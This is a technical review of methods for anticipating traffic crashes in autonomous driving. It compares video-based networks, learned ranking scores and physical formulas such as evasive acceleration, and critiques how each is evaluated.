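*World Model-Based End-to-End Scene Generation for Accident Anticipation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduces a dataset in which the crash comes at varying times, so a model gains nothing by counting frames. However, the safe clips come from a different collection, which causes another problem, described below.

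### When the danger began

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 0.8 seconds before impact. Three seconds earlier, the camera recorded an ordinary street, and some safe clip probably shows a street just like it. Labeling whole clips trains the network to score one of these scenes as risky and the other as safe. Giving early frames less weight reduces this contradiction, but it applies the same weighting curve to every crash. *RiskProp* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that danger grows slowly when a driver is distracted and jumps when a pedestrian suddenly appears.

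Some datasets include a human judgement of when each crash became foreseeable, but they mark different moments. *BADAS* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, 2025) compares three of them. DAD (Chan and colleagues) marks the start of abnormal behaviour, DoTA marks when the accident looks inevitable, and DADA-2000 marks when the other vehicle comes into view.

Goldshmidt and colleagues at the dashcam company Nexar asked ten people with defensive-driving certificates when they would start to act. Across 726 crashes, the median answer was 1.70 seconds before impact, and 90% of the answers were between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds.

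A reported lead time also depends partly on how the developers chose to label the training data. Goldshmidt and colleagues trained versions of their network that treated the last 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds before a crash as dangerous. Average precision hardly changed (0.930, 0.931 and 0.925), but the mean lead time rose from 3.1 to 3.9 to 4.6 seconds.

### Predicting when the crash will come

In *Accident Anticipation via Temporal Occurrence Prediction*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2025) train a network on the times of crashes, so annotators don't have to label danger. At each moment the network takes the last five frames, half a second of video, and outputs 20 scores for a crash in 0.1 seconds, 0.2 seconds, and so on up to 2.0 seconds. If the crash comes 1.3 seconds later, the correct output is 1 for the thirteenth score and 0 for the other 19. The system raises an alarm if any score passes a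 threshold.

Zhao and colleagues also changed how they measure success, averaging recall only over thresholds that keep the false alarm rate below a limit. The table gives their results on CAP, a collection of 11,727 crash videos, alongside the values that random guessing would produce.

| Time before the crash | No limit on false alarms | At most 10% false alarms | At most 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
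| 0.5 to 1.0 s | 94% | 67% | 34% |
| 1.0 to 1.5 s | 84% | 40% | 9% |
| 1.5 to 2.0 s | 72% | 21% | 2% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 5% | 0.5% |

The network recognises imminent crashes well but is poor at predicting them more than a second ahead. On the smaller DADA collection, average recall at 1.5 to 2.0 seconds before the crash was 0.7% under the 1% limit, hardly better than guessing.

Even the strict limit, a rate of 1%, allows about one false alarm a minute, the most that Zhao and colleagues consider acceptable. They count false alarms over half-second segments, of which there are 120 in a minute, so a rate of 10% means up to 12 false alarms a minute. Neighbouring alarms may merge into one warning, which would lower the number.

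The contribution of the new labels is less clear than the headline result suggests, because the better video network accounts for more of the gain. With the 10% limit, an ordinary frame-by-frame network with a single risk score averaged 28% over the three time ranges. Adding the 20 timed scores to that network lowered the average to 25%. Keeping the single score but switching to a network that analyses short snippets of video raised it from 28% to 37%, and the two changes together gave 43%. The timed scores help only if the network can already detect motion well.

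Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier studies had inflated their lead times by counting any alarm before a crash as an early warning, even if it sounded before anything had gone wrong. The new rule counts an alarm only if it sounds after the annotated start of the danger, and gives a missed crash a lead time of zero. Under this rule, the highest possible average lead time on CAP is 1.86 seconds, and the network achieved 0.86. The rule relies on the subjective annotation that the training avoids, and Zhao and colleagues judge that the annotated start is too early or too late in three of their four illustrated examples.

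### Passing risk back from the collision

RiskProp keeps a single score per frame but labels very few frames. In a crash video, the collision frame gets a 1 and a frame at the start gets a 0. For the frames in between, Zou and colleagues use the network's own output for the next frame as the target:

L = Σ_t (z_{t+1} − z_t)²,

where z_t is the score before the network squeezes it into the range 0 to 1. Training treats z_{t+1} as fixed, so only the earlier score moves. A high score at the collision pulls up the score 0.1 seconds before it, which then pulls up the one before that. By itself this would eventually raise the whole clip to the level of the collision. The label at the start prevents it, and so do the safe videos, in which every frame has the label 0.

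Another loss term compares two frames from the same crash video and penalises the network if the later frame has the lower score. If the earlier frame scores 0.6 and the later one 0.4, the penalty is 0.2 plus a small margin. The margin grows with the time between the frames and with the network's confidence.

Zou and colleagues tested RiskProp on CAP and on video from Nexar, with false alarms limited to 10%. On CAP, its average recall was 0.483, compared with 0.401 for the best earlier method in their comparison, and its mean lead time was 1.21 seconds. On the Nexar video, its average recall was 0.472, compared with 0.393 for the best earlier method, and its mean lead time was 0.96 seconds. They also trained the network with other labels, with and without the two extra terms.

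| Frames labelled as dangerous | CAP, without extra terms | CAP, with both | Nexar, without extra terms | Nexar, with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the annotated start of danger | 0.441 | 0.484 | 0.388 | 0.479 |
| The last 2 seconds | 0.412 | 0.480 | 0.420 | 0.454 |
| The collision only | 0.358 | 0.483 | 0.298 | 0.472 |

With the extra terms, the way the crash videos are labelled makes almost no difference. This is useful because collision times take little effort to annotate. But it doesn't support Zou and colleagues' claim that subjective labels mislead the network, since the version trained on those labels did just as well.

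RiskProp's result on CAP is also higher than that of the timed scores (0.483 against 0.429), but the two papers evidently ran different tests. GSC, an earlier graph-based network, scored 0.305 in the first paper and 0.378 in the second, a larger difference than the one between the two new methods.

### What the Nexar challenge tested

*Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) describes the public competition that the Nexar video comes from. The training set has 1,500 clips, each about 40 seconds long. Half show normal driving, 400 show collisions and 350 show near-collisions. Nexar reports that 282 teams made 1,625 submissions.

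Two features make this a better test than most. The camera saves a video when it registers hard braking or sudden acceleration, so the safe clips also contain abrupt manoeuvres. Every test clip with a collision or near-collision stops 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds before the event, so a model can't score well by recognising the impact. The final score is the mean of the average precision at these three times. With equal numbers of dangerous and safe clips, random guessing scores about 0.5.

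RiskProp reached 0.870, and *Progressive Risk Estimation for Accident Anticipation* (2026) reports 0.895, with 0.919 at half a second and 0.854 at a second and a half. Goldshmidt and colleagues adapted a large pretrained video network and reached 0.86 with the public training clips and 0.91 with 40,000 of Nexar's own. *FLaRA* (2026) also predicts how the scene will develop. Its advantage over BADAS in area under the ROC curve grows from 1.3 points at half a second to 5.4 points at a second and a half, which suggests that forecasting helps most when visible clues are weak.

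The clips that end longer before the event leave out the hardest events. Moura and colleagues made a clip ending 1.5 seconds before the event only if annotators had marked the first sign of danger earlier than that. That sign appears 1.6 seconds before the event on average, so many sudden events have no such clip. A result of 0.854 on these clips therefore describes how well a model finds foreseeable crashes, and the share of all crashes it could predict 1.5 seconds ahead is lower.

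The challenge also covers only cars and trucks that hit, or nearly hit, the front of the recording vehicle. When Goldshmidt and colleagues tried their public model on other events, it detected a noticeably smaller share of those involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and a far smaller share of those involving animals. *Beyond the Beep* (2026) describes how Nexar then enlarged its training set to 178,500 labelled videos. Nexar ran an earlier model on millions of drives, and people checked the high-scoring scenes. The model's confident false alarms were kept in the set as safe examples so that the next model could learn from them.

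### Crash videos without matching safe ones

A model needs safe clips to learn what harmless traffic looks like, and a tester needs them to count false alarms, but DoTA and DADA-2000 contain only accident videos. Goldshmidt and colleagues made 40 safe clips from the uneventful openings of DoTA videos. They then tested two older networks, DSTA and UString, on these and 327 crash clips. The networks' average precision was 0.92 and 0.90, but guessing would score about 0.89 because 89% of the clips were crashes. Their areas under the ROC curve were 0.55 and 0.54, so they could barely tell safe clips from crashes.

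Adding safe clips from another source can let a network separate them from crashes by picture quality rather than by the traffic. *VAGNet* (2026) examines this problem in CCD, a popular dataset whose crashes are mostly low-quality YouTube videos and whose normal clips are high-quality recordings from BDD100K. Many methods report an average precision above 99% on CCD, which *VAGNet* attributes mostly to the difference in quality. The dataset with varying crash times has the same weakness, since it combines accidents from DoTA with normal driving from BDD100K.

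*VAGNet* takes safe clips from the same dataset as the crashes, which keeps the camera and picture quality the same. When a dataset contains only accidents, it uses the normal driving before each one. Someone then has to decide when normal driving ended, so uncertainty about when danger began affects the safe examples as well.

Many crashes in these datasets also don't involve the ego vehicle, the one carrying the camera. Goldshmidt and colleagues found that, of the 165 crash clips in the DAD test set, 150 showed other road users colliding, only 13 involved the ego vehicle, and two were too short to use. A network trained on such clips may detect accidents well but still estimate risk to the ego vehicle poorly.

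This may explain some implausible lead times. On the Nexar test, DSTA and UString had mean lead times of 9.8 and 9.1 seconds in clips of about ten seconds, so their alarms must have sounded almost as soon as the video began. DSTA's average precision there was 0.53, but Zou and colleagues got 0.76 after retraining it for their own comparison. Much of its poor result in the BADAS comparison is probably due to its training data rather than its design.

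### Learning from pairs of moments

Li and colleagues, whose retest of GSSM appears above, use crash records without giving any frame a risk value. They ask only which of two moments is more dangerous, and they work with the motion of two vehicles instead of video. Three kinds of pair supply the answers:

- Later against earlier: in a sequence that leads to a crash or near-crash, the later moment counts as more dangerous.
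- Conflict against normal: any moment from such a sequence counts as more dangerous than any moment from an uneventful one.
- Worsened against original: the researchers copy a recorded moment and change one quantity for the worse, for example by shrinking the gap from 20 m to 15 m, and the altered copy counts as more dangerous.

A small neural network takes the 13 motion features that GSSM also uses and returns a score R. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns paired comparisons into a ranking, converts the difference between two scores into a probability that a is the more dangerous moment:

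P(a is more dangerous than b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b)))).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct order. Suppose the network scores a moment one second before impact at 1.2 and a moment three seconds before impact at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, which gives a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training therefore raises the later moment's score and lowers the earlier one's, with the strongest adjustments where the order is wrong.

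Li and colleagues give more weight to time-ordered pairs whose two moments are further apart, and to pairs with a worsened copy when the change is larger.

The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Li and colleagues fix the scale with a penalty, (R − r*)², that pulls the scores of moments around the impact towards a high reference value r*. Another penalty applies when an earlier moment in the sequence scores above a limit u, which is lower than r*. If u were 4, an earlier moment with a score of 4.5 would add 0.25 to the loss before weighting.

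### Training on 100-Car events and testing on SHRP2 crashes

The training data come from the 100-Car study, which recorded about 2 million miles (3.2 million km) of driving. After filtering, Li and colleagues had 180 conflict sequences and 129 safe ones. Pairing turned these few events into about 10,000 training pairs per round, but the pairs are far from independent because each round draws on at most 144 conflicts.

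The table compares GSSM's retest results with those of the new network and of other scores that Li and colleagues trained on pairs. High-recall ROC area is again the average share of safe sequences without an alarm when recall is at least 90%. The precision shown is the highest at any recall of at least 90%.

| Score | Test events | High-recall ROC area | Precision | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
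| GSSM | 100-Car | 82.82% | 97.16% | 3.49 s |
| GSSM, fine-tuned on time order | 100-Car | 83.18% | 97.35% | 3.54 s |
| Time advantage, emergency index and GSSM combined | 100-Car | 96.46% | 100.00% | 3.58 s |
| New network | 100-Car | 97.06% | 99.43% | 4.32 s |
| GSSM | SHRP2 crashes | 76.50% | 93.70% | 2.63 s |
| New network | SHRP2 crashes | 85.85% | 93.65% | 5.96 s |

The SHRP2 rows matter more because the new network was not trained on any of that study's data. The share of safe sequences with a false alarm, averaged over the high-recall range, falls from 23.5% to about 14%, while the best precision stays the same.

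Splitting the recall range reconciles these two results. Li and colleagues also report the area for recall of 80% and above, which is 89.85% for the network and 85.62% for GSSM. This implies that GSSM is slightly better between 80% and 90% recall, at 94.7% against 93.9%. The network's advantage comes entirely from the last tenth of the crashes, which GSSM can catch only by raising many false alarms. Those may be crashes in which the gap looked normal until late, although Li and colleagues don't analyse them separately.

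The combined score is almost as good as the network on the 100-Car events, although it has only nine adjustable numbers. It passes each of its three measures through an S-shaped curve and adds the results using learned weights. Much of the improvement over GSSM may therefore come from combining different kinds of evidence, which doesn't require a neural network. Li and colleagues report no SHRP2 result for the combined score, so it is unclear whether it would perform as well on new roads.

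Fine-tuning probably helped GSSM so little because its score still depends on a single distribution of spacing, which limits how much new comparisons can change the score.

### A suspiciously long warning

A lead time of 5.96 seconds is more than three times the 1.70 seconds at which the annotators in Goldshmidt and colleagues' study would typically have started to act. The network may pick up early signs that people miss. It could also have learned to recognise the kind of traffic in which conflicts occur, such as dense and fast traffic, and give a warning as soon as the sequence starts. This could happen because the conflict-against-normal pairs, like a whole-clip label, teach it to rank every moment of a conflict sequence above every normal moment, including moments before anything had gone wrong.

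The 100-Car result is consistent with this. Each conflict sequence starts at least 4.5 seconds before impact. If most aren't much longer, a mean lead time of 4.32 seconds means the alarm usually came near the start of the sequence. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, an alarm before the first sign of danger would count as false.

Requiring 90% of alarms to be correct doesn't exclude such early alarms, because an alarm counts as correct if the sequence ended in a conflict. The requirement is also easier to meet than it sounds, because there were 180 conflicts and only 129 safe sequences. A score that caught every conflict could raise 20 false alarms, one for every six or seven safe sequences, and still be 90% precise.

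Differences in sequence length may also inflate the figures. A safe sequence can be as short as two seconds, and a longer sequence gives a noisy score more chances to cross the threshold. If a score had a 10% chance of crossing by accident in each second, it would cross in 41% of five-second sequences and 19% of two-second ones. Both problems also affect GSSM and the formulas, so they cast more doubt on the absolute figures than on the comparison. Testing on sequences of equal length, with the first sign of danger marked in each, would show how much of the 5.96 seconds is real warning.

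### Does the score only count down?

If the later moment in each pair always counts as more dangerous, a score could order every pair correctly by estimating the time left until the sequence ends. An LSTM could do this by counting frames, but the network of Li and colleagues receives only one moment at a time and no clock, so it has to infer the remaining time from speeds and distances. That is reasonable to learn from a real crash sequence, since time to collision (TTC) is also an estimate of the time left.

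Near-crashes are more of a problem. In the earlier example, a car is 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, so it needs to decelerate at 2.5 m/s². The driver brakes, and three seconds later the gap is 3 m and the closing speed is 1 m/s. The required deceleration is now only about 0.17 m/s², so the danger has almost passed. But the time-ordered pair labels the later moment as more dangerous, and if this is the closest approach, the anchor pulls its score towards the maximum. The score may therefore react too strongly to small gaps that a driver already has under control.

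Li and colleagues offer a counter-example to the countdown explanation. In one 100-Car crash, the two vehicles' relative speed drops partway through the sequence, and the network's score dips moderately before rising again as the conflict intensifies. A score that only counted down to the crash would have kept rising. The example shows that the score responds to motion, but it is a single crash that the researchers chose as an illustration. The evidence would be stronger if the score also rose and fell in sequences where danger built up and then passed without a crash.

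The other two kinds of pair also discourage the network from learning a countdown, since neither depends on time within a sequence. When Li and colleagues trained on one kind of pair at a time, using 60% of the events, the high-recall area was 0.909 for time order, 0.896 for conflict against normal, and only 0.614 for worsened copies. The network can learn from worsened copies whether each quantity should raise or lower the score, but not how real conflicts develop.

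One of RiskProp's training terms penalises falling scores in crash videos. This partly explains why its average risk curves rise smoothly, so the curves aren't independent evidence that danger grows smoothly.

### Simulated crashes

Since real crashes are scarce, Li and colleagues also generated conflicts in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on straight roads, bends, junctions, roundabouts and motorway ramps. A network trained only on these simulated conflicts had a high-recall area of about 0.20 on real events, which is better than the 0.05 expected from guessing but far too low to be useful.

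A likely reason is that the simulated drivers react instantly and are never distracted. A standard formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, sets each vehicle's acceleration from its speed, the gap ahead and the closing speed. The simulated crashes come from awkward geometry, whereas many human crashes begin with a driver who reacts late or not at all.

Adding simulated pairs to a small amount of real data raised the area from 0.708 to about 0.835, but the gain almost disappeared when more real data was available. Simulation could still be useful for kinds of crash that studies have rarely recorded, though the experiment didn't test this directly.

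### Why a ranking is enough to warn but not to state a risk

An alarm with a threshold only needs scores that put moments in the right order. Pairs can't supply a collision probability, because one moment is more dangerous than another whether their collision risks are 0.002 and 0.001 or 0.9 and 0.1. The 0.69 in the worked pair is the model's confidence in the order of the two moments and doesn't indicate how often either leads to a crash. Anchoring fixes the top of the scale but doesn't attach a collision rate to any value below it.

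Video networks output a number between 0 and 1 that their developers often call a probability, but the number depends on the share of training clips that are dangerous. If half the training clips are dangerous, an output of 0.8 means odds of four to one that a clip is dangerous. In traffic where one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, the same evidence would give a probability of about 0.04%.

Li and colleagues report precision and lead times at the thresholds that worked best on the test events. They could identify those thresholds only because they knew the outcomes. A vehicle on the road needs a threshold fixed in advance, which is harder to choose. Setting the threshold on the 100-Car events and applying it unchanged to the SHRP2 crashes would show whether a given score means the same degree of danger in both datasets, but Li and colleagues report no such test.

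## Learned scores compared with physical formulas

GSSM and the network that learns from pairs of moments both outperformed two-dimensional TTC and similar formulas on recorded SHRP2 crashes. Those results depend on which formulas were compared, and a better formula might remove the advantage. It would also be easier to use, because a formula needs no training data and an engineer can check by hand why it gave a particular value. In April 2026 a team based mainly at Tsinghua University proposed such a formula, evasive acceleration, in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*.

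### How evasive acceleration works

Evasive acceleration (EA) is the smallest constant relative acceleration, in any direction, that keeps two road users from touching. The calculation first extends the present motion of both, which gives their relative position r₀(s) at each time s from now. Let C be the set of relative positions at which their outlines overlap. Then

EA = min |a|, such that r₀(s) + ½as² stays outside C for 0 ≤ s ≤ T.

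The Tsinghua team set T to 7 seconds. If the extended paths don't touch within that time, EA is zero.

In the earlier example, where a car is 20 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, braking alone requires 2.5 m/s². If both cars are 2 m wide and exactly in line, the follower can also escape by moving 2 m sideways in the 2 seconds before contact, which requires only 1 m/s². Adding a little braking lowers the total to about 0.98 m/s², which is the EA. At a gap of 5 m and the same closing speed, TTC is a quarter of its earlier value, but EA is about ten times higher, at 10 m/s², because braking requires 10 m/s² and a purely sideways escape would require 16 m/s².

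Because the acceleration is relative, either road user or both can supply it. The follower can accelerate sideways at 1 m/s², or the two cars can accelerate apart at 0.5 m/s² each.

The result depends on how the calculation projects each road user's current motion. If it assumed straight paths, a car following a bend would appear to need evasive action. The team therefore lets each road user either go straight or keep turning at its current rate, and averages EA over the four combinations. If one combination predicts a collision that takes 4 m/s² to avoid and the other three predict none, the average is 1 m/s², which is too little in the first case and unnecessary in the others. The 7-second horizon and the equal weights are both choices, although the team calls EA free of adjustable settings.

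EA also treats escape in every direction as equally easy. Even if the sideways escape in the example led into a barrier or an oncoming lorry, the formula would still give 0.98 m/s², because it includes only two road users at a time and uses no map. The team acknowledges these limits, and that EA leaves out how severe a collision would be.

### Two faults in time to collision

The Tsinghua team's criticism of TTC also covers the two-dimensional versions, which researchers wrote to handle turning and crossing traffic.

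One fault of time to collision (TTC) is that scenes with the same TTC can differ greatly in how hard the collision is to avoid. If two cars have a TTC of 2 seconds and their paths overlap by 10 cm, a sideways acceleration of 0.05 m/s² is enough to separate them. If the paths overlap by 2 m, it takes 1 m/s².

The other fault concerns timing. In one recorded merge at a junction, a car brakes to let another go first. EA rises to 1.21 m/s² and begins to fall once the car is braking at 1.42 m/s², so it tracks the effect of the manoeuvre. Anticipated collision time and two-dimensional TTC keep falling, to 1.37 and 1.64 seconds, and then jump to infinity when the cars' extended paths no longer touch. When these times are lowest, the cars need only 0.07 m/s² of additional acceleration to avoid contact, which over 1.64 seconds shifts their relative position by about 9 cm. An alarm set at an anticipated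 collision time of 1.5 seconds would have sounded when the driver had almost resolved the conflict.

Training or grading a planner on time-to-collision (TTC) has the same fault, because the planner would get its worst scores just as it yields correctly.

For contrast, the team shows a crash in Hunan in which one car hits the side of another. EA is 1.25 m/s² 1.7 seconds before impact and 31.97 m/s² 0.1 seconds before. Two cars braking or swerving at the limit of their tyres could together produce only about 20 m/s².

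At one point, the merge and the Hunan crash had almost the same EA, about 1.2 m/s². The merge ended safely because a driver braked, while in Hunan nobody acted in time. EA measures how much action is still needed, but the probability of a collision also depends on how likely someone is to take that action. A model could learn that likelihood from recorded driving, which is the best argument for adding learning to a good formula.

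### Testing the formula on crashes and ordinary conflicts

The team compared EA with six other formulas on 658 reconstructed crashes and 44,180 ordinary conflicts from Germany, China and the United States. (The counts listed for the five traffic datasets add up to only 43,380. The team also released the riskiest tenth of the conflicts, which has 4,418 scenarios and fits the larger total, so one of the five counts is probably wrong.)

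The first test measured how well each formula separates crashes from ordinary conflicts. The samples were every frame from 1.5 to 0.1 seconds before impact in each crash, and the single moment in each ordinary conflict that scored as most dangerous under that formula. The comparison is demanding because even a frame from 1.5 seconds before impact has to score higher than the worst moment of an ordinary conflict.

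EA had an AUPRC of 0.901 and an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.934. The other formulas had AUPRCs from 0.204 to 0.812 and AUCs from 0.458 to 0.865. Crash frames made up about 18% of the samples, so the weakest formula's AUPRC was close to that of random guessing. With thresholds set to flag only 1% of ordinary conflicts, EA flagged 75.9% of the crash frames, compared with 52.7% for a two-dimensional version of DRAC and 48.2% for two-dimensional TTC. When the team started the window 2 seconds before impact, EA's AUPRC fell to 0.848 and that of the next best formula fell to 0.746.

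The second test measured how early the alarms came. The team set each formula's threshold at a fixed percentile of its values in ordinary conflicts, so that every formula had the same false alarm rate. At the 99th percentile, for example, 1% of ordinary conflicts set off an alarm. An alarm counted only if it stayed on until the last frame before impact. The table gives median lead times in seconds. *Modified-Emergency Index (MEI)* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by members of the same team, introduced the modified emergency index for sideways conflicts.

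| Formula | 90th percentile | 95th | 99th | 99.5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive acceleration | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Two-dimensional DRAC | 1.30 | 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Modified emergency index | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Anticipated collision time | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| TTC | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| DRAC | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

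Unlike most tests of risk scores, this one also gives false alarm rates in real traffic. On urban roads, a threshold at the 90th percentile produces an alarm every 3.8 minutes, and one at the 99.5th produces an alarm every 77 minutes. On motorways, the intervals are 11 and 220 minutes.

Those rates make EA more useful for automatic braking than for warning people. A driver who needs 1 to 1.3 seconds to respond gains almost nothing from a 1.10-second lead time, and the threshold that gives 1.80 seconds would cause an alarm every few minutes in town. A system that brakes immediately at 8 m/s² could cut the car's speed by about 32 km/h in 1.10 seconds, compared with 14 km/h in the 0.50 seconds that two-dimensional TTC gives.

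### How much the number reveals about the outcome

The third test measures how much a formula's value at one moment reduces uncertainty about whether a crash will follow. At every tenth of a second from 3.0 to 0.1 seconds before the impact or closest approach, the team compared the 658 crashes and 40,417 ordinary conflicts that had complete recordings.

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If someone gives probability p to what then happens, the cost is −log₂ p bits, so a surprising outcome costs more than an expected one. Crashes make up 1.6% of these events. Someone who knows only that share and gives every event a 1.6% chance of a crash pays 5.96 bits for each crash and 0.023 bits for each ordinary conflict. The average is

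−0.016 log₂ 0.016 − 0.984 log₂ 0.984 ≈ 0.1185 bits.

This average, 0.1185 bits, is the most information that any formula could retain. For each formula and moment, the team fitted a curve that converts the formula's value into a crash probability, then applied the curve to events not used in the fitting. The retained information is 0.1185 minus the average log loss of those probabilities, in bits. A formula that gave every crash 100% and every ordinary conflict 0% would retain all 0.1185 bits, and one unrelated to the outcome would retain none.

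Fitting a curve allows a fair comparison between formulas with different units. It also means the test measures how informative a formula is, not whether its raw value can serve as a probability.

Averaged over the 3 seconds, EA retained 0.063 bits, or 53.5% of the maximum. The modified emergency index and two-dimensional TTC retained 0.048 bits each, and ordinary TTC retained 0.025. EA's lead over the better formulas was largest between 1 and 2 seconds before impact. At 3 seconds it retained only 11%, so even the best formula provided little information about the outcome. At 0.1 seconds it retained 99%, but all the two-dimensional formulas retained at least 96%.

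The paper's main result is that EA improves information retention by 54.2% to 241.4%. These figures average the percentage improvement at each moment, which gives great weight to early moments, when every formula retains very little information. Averaging the retained information first and then computing the percentage improvement gives smaller but still substantial gains of 31% over the modified emergency index and 157% over ordinary TTC.

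The team also fitted curves to pairs of formulas. Adding EA to the modified emergency index gained 0.0147 bits, while adding the index to EA gained only 0.0008. EA therefore contains nearly all the information that the index provides about the outcome. Some of the other figures are doubtful. By the paper's definitions, the difference between the two gains must equal the difference between the amounts of information that the two formulas retain on their own. For anticipated collision time, these differences are 0.029 and 0.019 bits, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong or come from a different calculation.

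### What could inflate the results

All the crashes come from one database, CIMSS-TA, and all the ordinary conflicts come from others, so a formula can separate the two groups partly because of differences in how the data were recorded. For example, paths reconstructed from crash evidence may be smoother than paths tracked from video, and a vehicle's current motion predicts its next few seconds better when its path is smooth. Differences in speed limits and road layout could have a similar effect.

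This matters more for the absolute figures than for comparisons between formulas, because every formula was tested on the same events. It could still favour some formulas over others. EA, for example, uses turn rates, which are sensitive to noise. Repeating the tests with crashes and ordinary driving from one source, such as SHRP2, would show whether it does.

The way the team selected ordinary conflicts may also favour EA. They kept an encounter only if TTC or one of its two-dimensional versions fell to 5 seconds or less, so even the harmless encounters are somewhat urgent by these measures. The effect is probably small, because 5 seconds is a loose limit and the alarm thresholds lie far out in the tail of each distribution.

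### The missing comparison with learned scores

All six baselines in the main results are formulas. The team didn't include GSSM or any other learned score, and Li and colleagues didn't include EA when they tested their network and GSSM. So there is no direct evidence on whether the best formula beats the best learned score.

The published figures can't replace such a test. EA's AUPRC of 0.901 is almost identical to the 0.900 GSSM reached in its own replay test, but dangerous samples made up 18% of one test and 41% of the other, and most of the dangerous events in GSSM's test were near-crashes.

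Li and colleagues' combined score, which came close to their neural network on the 100-Car events, offers an indirect clue. It did almost as well with only two components, GSSM and the emergency index, which, like EA, measures the evasive effort needed. Together they reached a high-recall ROC area of 96.1%, about 12 points more than either alone. Their fitted weights were nearly equal, at 1.81 for GSSM and 1.71 for the emergency index.

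The two measures evidently make different mistakes, which makes sense because the emergency index measures how hard a collision would be to avoid, while GSSM measures how unusual the spacing is. A short gap at equal speeds needs no evasive action yet, so a formula based on evasive effort gives it zero, but GSSM gives it a high score if drivers normally keep more room. The gain may be smaller with EA instead of the emergency index, since EA is the more informative formula. Both EA and GSSM have public code, so running them on the same crashes would take little work.

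### FutureRisk: learning within limits

Luo and colleagues designed FutureRisk, which starts from a physical formula and uses a neural network to adjust it within fixed limits. It scores a completed 4-second drive, divided into 20 steps.

For each neighbouring road user, the method first works out how much time the ego vehicle should have in hand:

safety time = reaction time + closing speed / available deceleration + a margin for uncertainty.

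With a reaction time of 1 second, a closing speed of 10 m/s, a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a margin of 0.25 seconds, the safety time is 2.5 seconds. These values are illustrative, since the real ones depend on the type of road user. The network can multiply this time by a factor between one half and two, so its typical safety time here is between 1.25 and 5 seconds. The network also sets how widely the safety time is spread around that typical value.

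A second output estimates when a critical event will occur. A critical event is a collision, or braking or swerving by either party that is above the 95th percentile for that type of encounter. For each time step, the network gives the probability that the event happens in that step, given that it hasn't happened already. Combining these probabilities gives F_k, the probability of an event by the end of step k.

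The risk from one neighbour is then the probability that the event comes before the safety time is over:

risk = Σ_k F_k w_k,

where w_k is the probability that the required safety time ends in step k. Any probability beyond 4 seconds goes with the last F. Suppose the required time is equally likely to be 2 or 3 seconds, and the probability of an event is 0.1 by 2 seconds and 0.3 by 3 seconds. The risk is then 0.2.

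Finally, the network may correct this figure by multiplying or dividing its odds by up to 7.4. This limit is loose enough that a risk of 0.2 can become anything from 0.03 to 0.65.

FutureRisk combines the neighbours by the multiplication described at the start, a rule called noisy-OR that treats each one as an independent chance of trouble:

R = 1 − Π_j (1 − R_j).

The rule usefully scores several moderate threats higher than one, but it can overstate the total risk. Twenty neighbours scored at 0.05 each give a combined score of 0.64, even if most of them are dangerous for the same reason and would become harmless if the ego vehicle slowed down.

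Luo and colleagues report that about 70% of each score remains attributable to the physical formula. However, that share includes everything calculated before the final correction, including the learned adjustment of the safety time and the learned event times. The physical formula's own share must therefore be smaller, but the reported figure doesn't show by how much.

### Results on DeepAccident and Bench2Drive

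Luo and colleagues trained FutureRisk on DeepAccident, a set of simulated accidents and near-accidents with collision labels, then applied it unchanged to Bench2Drive, another simulated dataset. About 20% of the DeepAccident scenes end in a collision, so random guessing would give an AUPRC of about 0.20.

| Score | DeepAccident, AUC | DeepAccident, AUPRC | Bench2Drive, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureRisk | 0.793 | 0.490 | 0.827 |
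| Forward TTC, two-dimensional | 0.685 | 0.425 | not given |
| Post-encroachment time | 0.667 | 0.303 | not given |
| Unsupervised network | 0.662 | 0.452 | 0.990 (circular) |
| GSSM | 0.567 | 0.226 | 0.817 |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 0.529 | 0.199 | 0.662 |

Forward time-to-collision (TTC) follows the general framework in Li and colleagues' *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics*, which treats the older one-dimensional measures as special cases. The unsupervised network groups sequences of TTC values and manoeuvres without using labels. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of rules for minimum distances.

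The DeepAccident column overstates FutureRisk's advantage over GSSM, because FutureRisk had trained on scenes from that dataset and GSSM only on real human driving. On Bench2Drive, which was new to both, FutureRisk's lead was 0.010, compared with 0.226 on DeepAccident. Even that lead is uncertain. Bench2Drive has no collision labels, so Luo and colleagues made them by testing whether vehicle outlines overlap, and FutureRisk's training target uses the same test. The way the labels were made also explains the unsupervised network's 0.990, because the TTC values that it takes as input define the labels. Luo and colleagues mark that figure as circular and base their claims about collisions on DeepAccident.

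FutureRisk also uses more information than some of the methods it is compared with. It uses the whole recorded window, including any collision, while Forward TTC projects each vehicle's present motion. An AUC of 0.793 is modest for a method whose input includes the outcome.

Collision labels can't show whether a score ranks collision-free scenes sensibly, so Luo and colleagues also compared the scores with the hardest evasive manoeuvre in each of those scenes. On DeepAccident, the learned score FutureRisk had a rank correlation of 0.276. Two-dimensional Forward TTC, a hand-written rule, did about as well (0.274), and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, another hand-written rule, did better (0.363). On Bench2Drive, FutureRisk had the highest correlation, 0.436, compared with 0.317 for GSSM.

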